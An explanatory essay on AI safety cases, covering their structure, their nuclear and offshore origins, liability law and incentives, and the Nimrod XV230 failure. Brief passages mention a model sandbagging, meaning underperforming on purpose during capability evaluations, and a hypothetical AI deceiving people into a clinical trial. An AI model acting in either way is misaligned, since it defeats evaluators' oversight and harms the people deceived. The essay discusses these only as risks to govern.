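# Do AI safety cases serve legal defence after an incident or the prevention of harm?

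## What is an AI safety case, and in what senses can it be defensible?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades because they cannot legally operate without one. Since 2024, researchers and companies have applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer might write a safety case before releasing a model, to show that the model will not escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Critics fear that developers will write them mainly to protect themselves before regulators and courts, without reducing the danger to everyone else.

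In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that a safety case requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable and explain why the evidence is enough to show it. A folder of test results or a checklist of good practices does not make that argument. They assume the system is unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. A safety case covers one particular system, whereas the "safety frameworks" that AI companies publish are company-wide policies. A risk report, which is a developer's published assessment of its models' risks, may or may not contain a full argument of this kind.

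### The parts, on one example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot give attackers serious help. They offered the template as a proof of concept for the models of 2024.

Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the template narrows it in steps. It first describes a way harm could come about, specifying a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The template then defines "serious help" as raising that person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. To stand in for the real attack, it uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice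 system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To set a threshold, evaluators measure how people at each skill level do on these challenges without the model. Then they test the model.

| Part | What it is | In the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the developer wants others to accept | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects evidence to claim | The attack requires finding and exploiting weaknesses; a model that fails fair tests of both skills cannot help much with the attack |
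| Evidence | Facts that bear on the claim | Scores below the apprentice threshold, with records of how the evaluators ran the tests |
| Context | The setting and assumptions within which the argument holds | Access through the developer's own servers, for as long as the model's abilities stay within a set margin |
| Defeater | A stated doubt that, if true, would undermine a step | The evaluators may have picked tasks that the model does badly |

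The safety case depends mostly on its argument. Even if the scores are accurate, the conclusion can be wrong because the challenges don't resemble a real attack or because the evaluators didn't get the model's best work out of it. The second failure can happen when evaluators give up too early or withhold useful tools, or when the model underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some supporting claims without defending them, including the claim that these two failures cover all the important ways of underestimating a model.

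Two of the defeaters in Goemans and colleagues' template concern financial incentives. Because the company wants to release its model, evaluators may choose tasks that the model fails. The plan for dealing with unforeseen kinds of attack relies partly on the developer's willingness to take the model offline, which developers have strong incentives not to do. Goemans and colleagues don't work out an answer to either defeater. For the first, they suggest having outsiders validate the tasks, and they leave the second to whoever writes a complete case.

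"Safe enough" also has no settled meaning. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, mention 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because it would suggest a precision nobody can currently deliver. That seems the most honest of the three approaches, but it leaves more open to dispute because a reviewer has less to check.

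Inability is the first of four arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe. They expect that as models become more capable, developers will argue from control (the model could do harm, but safeguards stop it), then from trustworthiness (the model could do harm, but reliably will not), and eventually from deference to AI advisers whose judgement people have reason to trust.

### From nuclear licensing to AI

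The practice began in Britain after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The fire led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and with it the duty to produce a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, 2016). Historians of the method usually count from the 1965 Act. Safety cases spread to the offshore oil industry after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1990). Regulations followed in 1992. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives 30 November 1995 as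 the end of the transition period, after which operating without an accepted case was unlawful.

In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues published a detailed framework for AI safety cases, and pointed to the use of safety cases in six British industries. In October Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, described how companies and regulators might use them. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) took up the subject the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, trace this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They think the people writing about safety cases for AI have dropped much of the original method.

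### Who reads a safety case

Cullen wrote in his report, quoted in the textbook chapter *The Purpose of a Safety Case*, that a company produces its safety assessment chiefly "to assure itself that its operations are safe". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still takes that view. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, calls the operator the "owner and prime user" of the document and puts independent review second. In an AI company, the equivalent users are the executives or board members who decide on a release. They want to know whether to go ahead and what would change that decision.

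A regulator wants to know whether the developer has met its legal duties, in enough detail to reject the safety case if it has not. In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, the sociologist Hopkins (2012) treats this power to reject as part of what the word "case" means, since the operator has to make its case to somebody who can turn it down. His emphasis differs from Cullen's, but the two are compatible, because a company may be the main user of its own argument and still need an outsider to stop it from believing the argument too easily.

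An outside reviewer checking the cyber case would ask for transcripts of the test runs, both the chosen and the rejected tasks, and a chance to try the model. Clymer and colleagues also propose that reviewers read a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

The public wants to know whether to trust the developer, but usually has the least information. Sujan and colleagues note that most safety cases in established industries are confidential. Buhl and colleagues warn that AI safety cases may also stay partly unpublished, and may be too long and technical for most readers.

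A court is the last to read a safety case and, unlike earlier readers, knows that the accident happened. A judge wants to establish what the developer foresaw, what it did in response and what else it could reasonably have done. Buhl and colleagues mention this use, saying that a regulator could go back to a safety case to assess whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model.

### Two meanings of "defensible"

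Specialists use "defensible" as praise. Feakins and colleagues define safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe. By this they mean *defensible in argument*, or able to survive informed challenge before anyone makes the decision. To test the cyber case for this, the developer would ask someone who knows how intruders work to challenge the choice of tasks or rerun the tests with better tools. If she shows that the argument fails, the developer has to fix the model or its safeguards, or delay the release.

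The critics worry about *legal defence*, the use of a record to protect a developer when others judge its conduct after an incident. Here the challenger is a prosecutor or an opposing lawyer, and the developer succeeds by showing that it behaved reasonably, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

The same safety case can help prevent harm and serve as a legal defence. ONR expects operators to identify weaknesses in their own safety cases, and the cyber template does so by admitting that the evaluators may have chosen tasks the model fails. Before release, a reviewer can use that admission to decide what to investigate. After an attack, it is evidence in court that the developer knew of the problem. But if the next sentence records that independent experts then checked the tasks and replaced the weak ones, the same passage is also evidence of care. An honest and well-argued case may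 therefore be the best legal defence a careful developer has. The two uses conflict when someone deletes the admission because it would sound bad in court, or adds many pages of procedure that no engineer will read.

Prevention is different from both of these qualities. It means reducing the probability or severity of harm, whether or not anyone can later prove the reduction. A sound argument that a model is harmless does not change the model. Prevention comes from what people do while they write and read the case, such as finding and fixing a weakness or deciding not to release the model.

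### The legal terms

Suppose the developer releases the model, and a year later an amateur uses it to shut down a water company's pumps. The water company sues. Five legal ideas determine how useful the safety case is to each side.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A safety case is important in a negligence claim because it is a dated record of what the developer foresaw and what it did in response.

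Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how much care it took. A record of careful reasoning would therefore not defeat a claim, although the two sides could still dispute whether the model caused the damage.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The water company's lawyers could ask for the published safety case as well as the drafts, the reviewers' objections and the emails about them.

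Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, and material prepared for litigation, from the other side. An engineering document does not normally become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy.

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a firm from liability if the firm meets set conditions. If the only condition were filing a safety case, filing one would protect the firm even if the argument in it were poor.

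Safety cases have long been connected to litigation. British operators have to show that they have reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that Sujan and colleagues trace to a 1949 lawsuit over the death of a National Coal Board employee. In effect, the court required an employer to reduce a risk unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Hopkins explains why extensive documentation gives limited protection under such a duty. An operator cannot use its hazard review as a defence if the review missed hazards that a reasonable operator would have found, and even following normal industry practice does not necessarily meet the duty. Where courts examine the content of a safety case that closely, a developer that wants a good legal defence has some reason to want a good safety argument too.

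### How the purpose can shift without a plan

In 2025 a taskforce led by John Fingleton reviewed nuclear regulation for the British Prime Minister. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), recommended returning the safety case to its original purpose as a document for operators to use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since adopted the same goal. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance, meant to help operators move away from documents they produce mainly to satisfy regulatory process. The taskforce wanted cheaper and faster construction, which gave it a motive to see paperwork as waste. ONR's agreement is stronger evidence of the problem, because its own inspectors were the audience for that paperwork.

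Sujan and colleagues describe similar problems in other industries. In the car industry, some safety cases had become bulky files that did little more than satisfy the wording of a standard. In petrochemicals, they saw a risk that operators would hire consultants to write a standard report and learn little about their own sites. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, coined the term "paper safety" for documents that declare a system safe without making it safer.

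Even if nobody plans it cynically, after enough rounds of review a safety case suits its reviewer very well but hardly suits the people who use it. When an inspector returns a case because a section is missing, the writers include that section in every later case, but nobody returns a case because the night shift has stopped reading it.

The nuclear and car examples are evidence of drift towards routine compliance, which is a separate cause from fear of lawsuits. But a firm that has documented every step for its regulator already has much of the file its lawyers would want after an accident. Sincere overconfidence can produce a similar file, when developers who are sure their system is safe collect evidence that supports their view. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need to know how the developer handled doubts about the system, and those doubts may not appear in the finished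 document.

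## Why might a developer spend on legal defence rather than on prevention?

A court can judge a developer only on evidence, so a precaution that nobody can prove does not help the developer at trial, however well it works. The legal scholars Parchomovsky and Stein (2010) argue in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior* that people who understand this change their behaviour long before any trial, to obtain evidence that would help them. Doctors order unnecessary and sometimes harmful tests so that their records show they did more than their duty. Landowners let a harmful activity continue longer to collect stronger proof of the damage. The police sometimes allow an offender to carry out a crime because it improves the chance of a conviction.

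Parchomovsky and Stein think this happens in almost every area of law, and they see no easy way to stop it. They also point out that good evidence makes trials cheaper and more accurate, which sometimes outweighs the waste. The same is true of safety cases. A full record helps a court tell a careful developer from a careless one, so more evidence is a problem only when it takes the place of care.

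Firms may also skip a good precaution because nobody could prove it was needed. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane, knowing that an injured person would struggle to show the need for a newer one. If the firm had to pay for every crane accident, it would have a reason to buy the safer crane even if nobody could prove the need.

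Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) defines the best level of care for society as the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm an accident does. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and the harm, so it minimises the same sum and chooses the best level. Under negligence, a firm that meets the court's standard of care pays nothing for accidents. If the court sets that standard at the best level, the firm again chooses it.

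But a court can only include in its standard of care what it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Nobody can measure that after a crash, so the negligence rule gives drivers too little reason to do it. Strict liability gives them a reason, because they pay for the crash whether or not they were careful.

Many precautions in frontier AI, like a driver's check of the mirror, are hard to verify afterwards. A court can read a table of test scores, but it will have more trouble learning whether the evaluators kept trying after their first attempts failed, or whether anyone followed up a strange transcript. In the cyber example, the scores mean little unless someone did that work.

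A firm may also have less to lose than the people it puts at risk. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell shows that such a defendant ignores any loss beyond its assets. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

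### A worked example

A hypothetical developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. After an accident, a court would find the developer negligent 60% of the time, so its expected liability is $60 million a year.

The developer can buy either containment or paperwork for $10 million a year. Containment means controls that keep the model from acting outside the systems it is supposed to use. It halves the chance of an accident, but a court cannot observe it. The paperwork cuts the chance of a negligence finding from 60% to 20% but does not make an accident less likely.

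Containment cuts expected liability to $30 million (1% × 60% × $5 billion), which saves the developer $30 million. Paperwork cuts it to $20 million (2% × 20% × $5 billion), which saves $40 million. A developer that looks only at its legal costs will buy the paperwork. The expected harm to everyone else then stays at $100 million a year, while containment would have reduced it to $50 million.

The table compares this result with what happens under other rules and conditions. All amounts are per year.

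| Situation | Expected liability if the developer buys nothing | Containment saves | Paperwork saves | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, containment hidden from the court | $60 million | $30 million | $40 million | Paperwork |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | Nothing | Containment |
| Negligence, containment hidden, developer can pay at most $500 million | $6 million | $3 million | $4 million | Neither |
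| Strict liability, developer can pay at most $500 million | $10 million | $5 million | Nothing | Neither |
| Negligence, containment visible to the court | $60 million | $50 million | $40 million | Containment |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose containment over paperwork, because it pays after every accident whether or not it was negligent. If the developer can pay at most $500 million, neither purchase is worth the money. Even under strict liability, containment would then cost $10 million and save only $5 million.

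In the last row, the containment is the same, but the developer can now prove it to the court, which finds it as persuasive as the paperwork. Containment then lowers both the chance of an accident and the chance of a negligence finding. Expected liability drops to 1% × 20% × $5 billion, or $10 million, and the developer saves $50 million.

The numbers in this example make the conflict easy to see, but small changes to them can reverse the developer's preference. Expected liability is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a negligence finding, times the damages. The developer therefore prefers whichever purchase makes the larger proportional cut. Here, paperwork cuts the chance of a negligence finding by two-thirds, while containment cuts the chance of an accident by half. If the paperwork lowered the chance of a negligence finding only to 40%, it would save $20 million, and the developer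 would prefer containment. An accident also drives away customers. If it cost the developer a further $1 billion in lost business, hidden containment would be worth another $10 million a year, making it as valuable as the paperwork.

A bigger budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Once the developer has bought the paperwork, its expected liability falls to $20 million. Hidden containment would then cost $10 million and save only $10 million, so even a developer that can afford both has little financial reason to add it.

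The negligence rule does have one advantage over strict liability when a firm cannot pay in full. Shavell points out that a firm can escape liability entirely under negligence by taking proper care, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Suppose a court would always find the developer negligent if it lacked containment, and never otherwise. Containment would then be worth buying for any developer with more than $500 million to lose, compared with more than $1 billion under strict liability. This advantage depends on the court seeing the containment.

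### When evidence depends on care

The developer in the example chooses paperwork over prevention partly because paperwork costs a careless developer no more than a careful one. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, argues that a regulator facing firms that will lie whenever they profit from it should ask for evidence that is cheaper to produce for firms that have obeyed the rules, an approach economists call costly signalling.

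In Sanchirico's example, obeying a regulation costs a firm $100,000. The regulator will fine the firm $130,000 unless it presents certain evidence, which costs $20,000 to produce if the firm has obeyed and $140,000 if it has not. A firm that has obeyed spends $20,000 on the evidence, while a firm that has not pays the $130,000 fine because that is cheaper than producing the evidence. Obeying therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, which is more than the $100,000 it costs.

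If evidence costs every firm the same amount, it gives none of them a reason to obey. Every firm would present it at $50, and none would at $1 million. Evidence changes behaviour only when it costs dishonest firms more than honest ones. A safety case can therefore be very expensive and still not help a regulator distinguish between them.

Cross-examination creates such a difference because false witnesses need more coaching to keep their stories consistent. Expert testimony can do the same if experts charge more to contradict their professional judgement. In an AI safety case, a general description of the company's testing process resembles the $50 evidence, since any developer can write one. A careless developer would find it much harder to supply full transcripts, or an outside team's attempt to repeat the tests with better tools.

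Sanchirico contrasts this with an older worry that rewarding a visible task will draw effort away from an invisible one. Teachers, for example, may drill their pupils in exam technique and neglect creativity. In his model the two tasks support each other, because doing the invisible work makes the visible evidence cheaper to produce. Safety cases could work either way. A safety case can turn the first row of the table into the last if it requires the developer to show its containment working, but it is just the paperwork if the developer can write it equally well without any containment.

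In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers write a safety case for each major model release and include any unexpected abilities discovered during training. They expect this to make the models safer and to protect developers legally by showing that they took due care. They also think courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

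Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their most direct legal evidence is a study of nuclear governance by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, attorneys and insurers suggested that thorough documentation can reduce an operator's liability. This supports the claim about legal protection but doesn't show that the documents prevented accidents. Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear industry overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. They conclude that documentation has to record active engagement with risks. That seems right, but it means the benefit depends on a kind of document that a developer seeking only legal protection might not write.

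Paperwork alone can be less valuable to a developer if courts examine the precautions actually taken. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty after comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. In the worked example, the chance of a negligence finding might stay near 60% under such scrutiny, however much paperwork the developer produced.

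### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Strict liability looks like a direct remedy for spending on legal defence rather than prevention, because it makes evidence of care pointless to collect. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for it on broader grounds. Negligence law only requires developers to adopt well-established safety practices, and nobody yet has practices that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better ones. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

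American courts usually apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell wants them to drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which he finds in no other country. He thinks it makes little sense to exempt a dangerous activity because many people engage in it. The requirement could matter for AI, since a court might well regard a widely used model as common.

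Critics of strict liability usually object that it discourages useful activities. Weil replies that it does so only when an activity's risks exceed its expected benefits. But under strict liability a developer pays for all the harm its model causes, and it does not collect all the benefits. If a model helps researchers find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because it is more sensitive to benefits of this kind. Weil would rather subsidise them directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes.

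Their disagreement depends largely on how well governments can target those subsidies. If governments target them badly, strict liability may stop some projects that are worth their risks. But the objection concerns how much AI development there should be, and it gives developers no reason to prefer paperwork to containment in the projects that go ahead.

Another objection is that people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. A water company might leave its pump controls exposed to the internet if a developer would pay for the damage from any attack. Shavell notes that courts can deal with this by refusing compensation to careless victims. Victims may still take part in a risky activity too often, because no liability rule based only on care can give both sides the right incentives about how much of the activity to do. This objection seems weaker for harms that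 fall mostly on strangers who cannot protect themselves.

A more serious problem is that strict liability fails when the developer cannot pay. Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a clinical trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond compensation).

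This has practical problems, some of which Weil acknowledges. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation. A developer that can pay at most $500 million, as in two rows of the table, could not pay a $2 billion award either. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also grants that developers might work to eliminate small warning accidents without doing much about catastrophic ones. They would then be improving whatever the court measures, which is the original problem in a new form.

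Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous abilities of their models. Insurance can make a developer pay for risks that exceed its own assets. But Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe that care. Otherwise it weakens the incentive to take care, because the insured firm no longer has its own money at stake. An insurer therefore needs much the same evidence as a court, but it can ask for that evidence before an accident, when it can still refuse to cover the developer.

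Kierans and colleagues would instead limit the liability of developers that obtain a safety certificate. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of the American nuclear industry. A cap would make costs predictable and might persuade developers to seek certification. But in the worked example, a $500 million cap has the same effect as a $500 million limit on assets, and leaves the developer with no legal reason to buy containment. Prevention would then depend entirely on what the certificate requires. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because regulators know how to make a power plant safe but not how to make very capable AI safe.

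Ramakrishnan argues that under both negligence and strict liability, the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to find those risks. An internal finding can show that the developer foresaw the harm, which matters in a negligence case, and it could still help a victim prove under strict liability that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan would let some victims put their case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, for example when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles an intentional crime. That would make paperwork less useful to the developer. But he thinks no change to liability rules can fully solve the disclosure problem, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before an accident.

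### Six signs to look for

An outsider usually cannot see why a developer wrote a safety case, but can more easily judge whether it could have prevented harm. Six signs for judging this follow from the arguments above.

1. The developer wrote the case before it made the decision. A case that it finishes after releasing the model may still help in court, but it can no longer stop the release.

2. The case could have changed the decision. The best evidence would be a test result that the developer had agreed in advance would lead to a delay, or a release that it did delay. If executives had already announced the date and would have kept to it whatever the tests showed, the case had little chance to prevent harm.

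3. The case records open doubts. Because doubts can count against the developer in court, one that thinks only about its defence may prefer to leave them out.

4. Someone able to refuse the case read it. This could be a regulator, an insurer or a board that can block the release. Such a reader can ask for evidence that would be expensive to fake and can turn the developer down if it does not arrive.

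5. The developer revises the case when the evidence changes. Containment that worked at release may fail against a new method of attack. A developer concerned only with its defence has less reason to revise, because a new version may amount to an admission that the old one was wrong.

6. The case covers precautions that are hard to prove. These include how persistently evaluators tried to make the model misbehave, and whether staff felt free to stop a test. They are the precautions that a developer is most likely to neglect if it spends money only where a court will notice.

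The second and fourth signs probably deserve the most weight, because a developer can't easily meet them with better writing. The sixth follows most directly from the economic theory but is the hardest to check. An outsider might have to interview the evaluators or watch them work, because a developer can easily claim in the case that they were persistent.

A case can fail these tests even if the developer had no legal motive. A team that ran out of time may write its case after the decision. A team that believes its model is harmless may record no doubts and see no reason to look for new evidence. Drafts, budgets or messages about what to leave out would be better evidence of a legal motive.

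## How did the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft fail?

Outsiders rarely see the drafts, budgets and meetings behind a safety case, but they did after the loss of XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet eighteen months earlier.

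The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His team read thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec. He had no statutory powers and worked in the ministry's premises. But Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* considers him undoubtedly independent, because he named the people at fault. Pennington had chaired a public inquiry into a food poisoning outbreak.

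### A fire without a broken part

Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in flight when its crew received fire and smoke warnings almost together. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that the aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute. Six minutes after the first warning, someone in another aircraft saw it explode. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic extinguisher covered that part of the fuselage.

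The fire began in a compartment next to a fuel tank, where fuel reached a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. In the Review's summary, which a training firm reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concludes that the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. He traces the danger to three design decisions by the manufacturer: fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system fed by the duct in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

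If the fuel did overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator after the Review, and the authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the duct and the valve that released the fuel both worked as designed. Mechanics had maintained the aircraft correctly and the crew had flown it correctly. An inspection for faulty parts would therefore have missed the danger. To find it, someone had to consider the design as a whole and notice that fuel could reach hot metal, which is the kind of analysis a safety case is supposed to prompt. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

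### Who wrote, checked and accepted the safety case

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already started in April 2001 and continued until March 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

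Accounts of the safety case's cost differ slightly. Pennington quotes the Review's figure, "in excess of £400,000". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives £400,000. Haddon-Cave later spoke of "several hundred thousand pounds".

BAE Systems delivered an analysis with 40% of the hazards still "Open", meaning that the engineers had not yet resolved them, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Some hazards were both, including H73, a fire caused by the hot duct. For many open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

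At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished its work on the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry of Defence's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, with little supervision, and did not read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

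The ministry's team then had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the work was still going on, the same kind of duct had burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".

The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case never recognised that fuel from the overflow valve could run back along the fuselage and into the compartment, although crews had already seen fuel escape from that valve. They listed the hot duct as a fire hazard, but nobody assessed it properly. This second failure seems more damaging, because dealing with the duct could have prevented the fatal fire however the fuel got in.

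### Errors that a mechanic could have corrected

The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority goes through them one by one.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
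| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The first claim, that a compartment could put out its own fires, probably did the most harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to ask how a fire might start. Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected the other three errors from daily experience. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only computer terminal that gave full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

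### "Safe anyway"

Nearly everyone involved in the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thinks this assumption fatally undermined the whole process. People thought they were documenting what they already knew, so the work turned into paperwork. They treated open hazards as forms to complete and were not alarmed that one might cause a fire.

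Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a fleet has a 2% chance each year of a catastrophic fire. Its chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The fleet is therefore more likely than not to have a clean record, even with a risk that few people would accept.

Three changes also made the Nimrod's early decades of service a poorer guide to its safety in 2006. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began. The RAF had been using its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s, and it kept them flying longer than planned because their replacement was late.

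This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion already held. The people who showed it may have been sincere, which makes the problem harder to deal with. The threat of punishment does little to change the behaviour of someone who sees no danger.

### The twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod's safety case was unusual. He listed twelve shortcomings he found in a significant proportion of military safety cases, and said they had produced a culture of "paper safety".

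Four of the criticisms concern the documents. Safety cases were too long, sometimes to justify a consultant's invoice. They used obscure language, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and cost too much for the risks they addressed.

The ministry routinely hired outside consultants to write its safety cases, and some of them had never seen the aircraft in question. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft contributed little or nothing.

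People writing safety cases for older aircraft searched through decades of design records, which Haddon-Cave calls "archaeology", and then described the aircraft as originally designed, ignoring wear and age. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but paid little attention to whether the argument was good, and the finished documents then went unused.

The last two shortcomings explain many of the others. Haddon-Cave calls one of them "compliance only". Authors wrote safety cases because a rule required them, and used the same mechanical format each time. In some consultancies, secretaries prepared them. These safety cases also tended to conclude that the aircraft was safe, which was the answer the customer or designer wanted. An author who only has to comply can stop once every heading has text under it. Looking for unlisted hazards takes more work, and the author gets no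 credit under the rule for finding one.

The other fault is what Haddon-Cave calls "self-fulfilling prophecies". People writing safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. He warns that a popular type of diagram encourages this, because the writer puts the conclusion at the top and then fills in support underneath.

These complaints were older than the Nimrod's safety case. Haddon-Cave cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which heard evidence that rail companies wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations. One witness, a former railway inspector, said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

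### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method and change the name. A "risk case" would remind its authors that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. He defined it as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Each type of aircraft would have one, covering its whole life, and the military would write and maintain it. He set out six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED:

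- *Succinct*: short enough for the main hazards to stand out.
- *Home-grown*: written by the organisation that runs the risk, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.
- *Accessible*: available to front-line staff, unlike a file on one terminal in Chadderton.
- *Proportionate*: effort that matches the danger.
- *Easy to understand*: plain language, so that a mechanic can spot a mistake.
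- *Document-lite*: no more paper than the argument needs.

The ministry rejected the new name on the grounds that "name changes will add confusion", and said it would achieve the same intent without one, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. It adopted the principles and gave ownership of each safety case to the commanders responsible for operating the aircraft, but it would still rely on manufacturers for the initial design safety case. The panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter.

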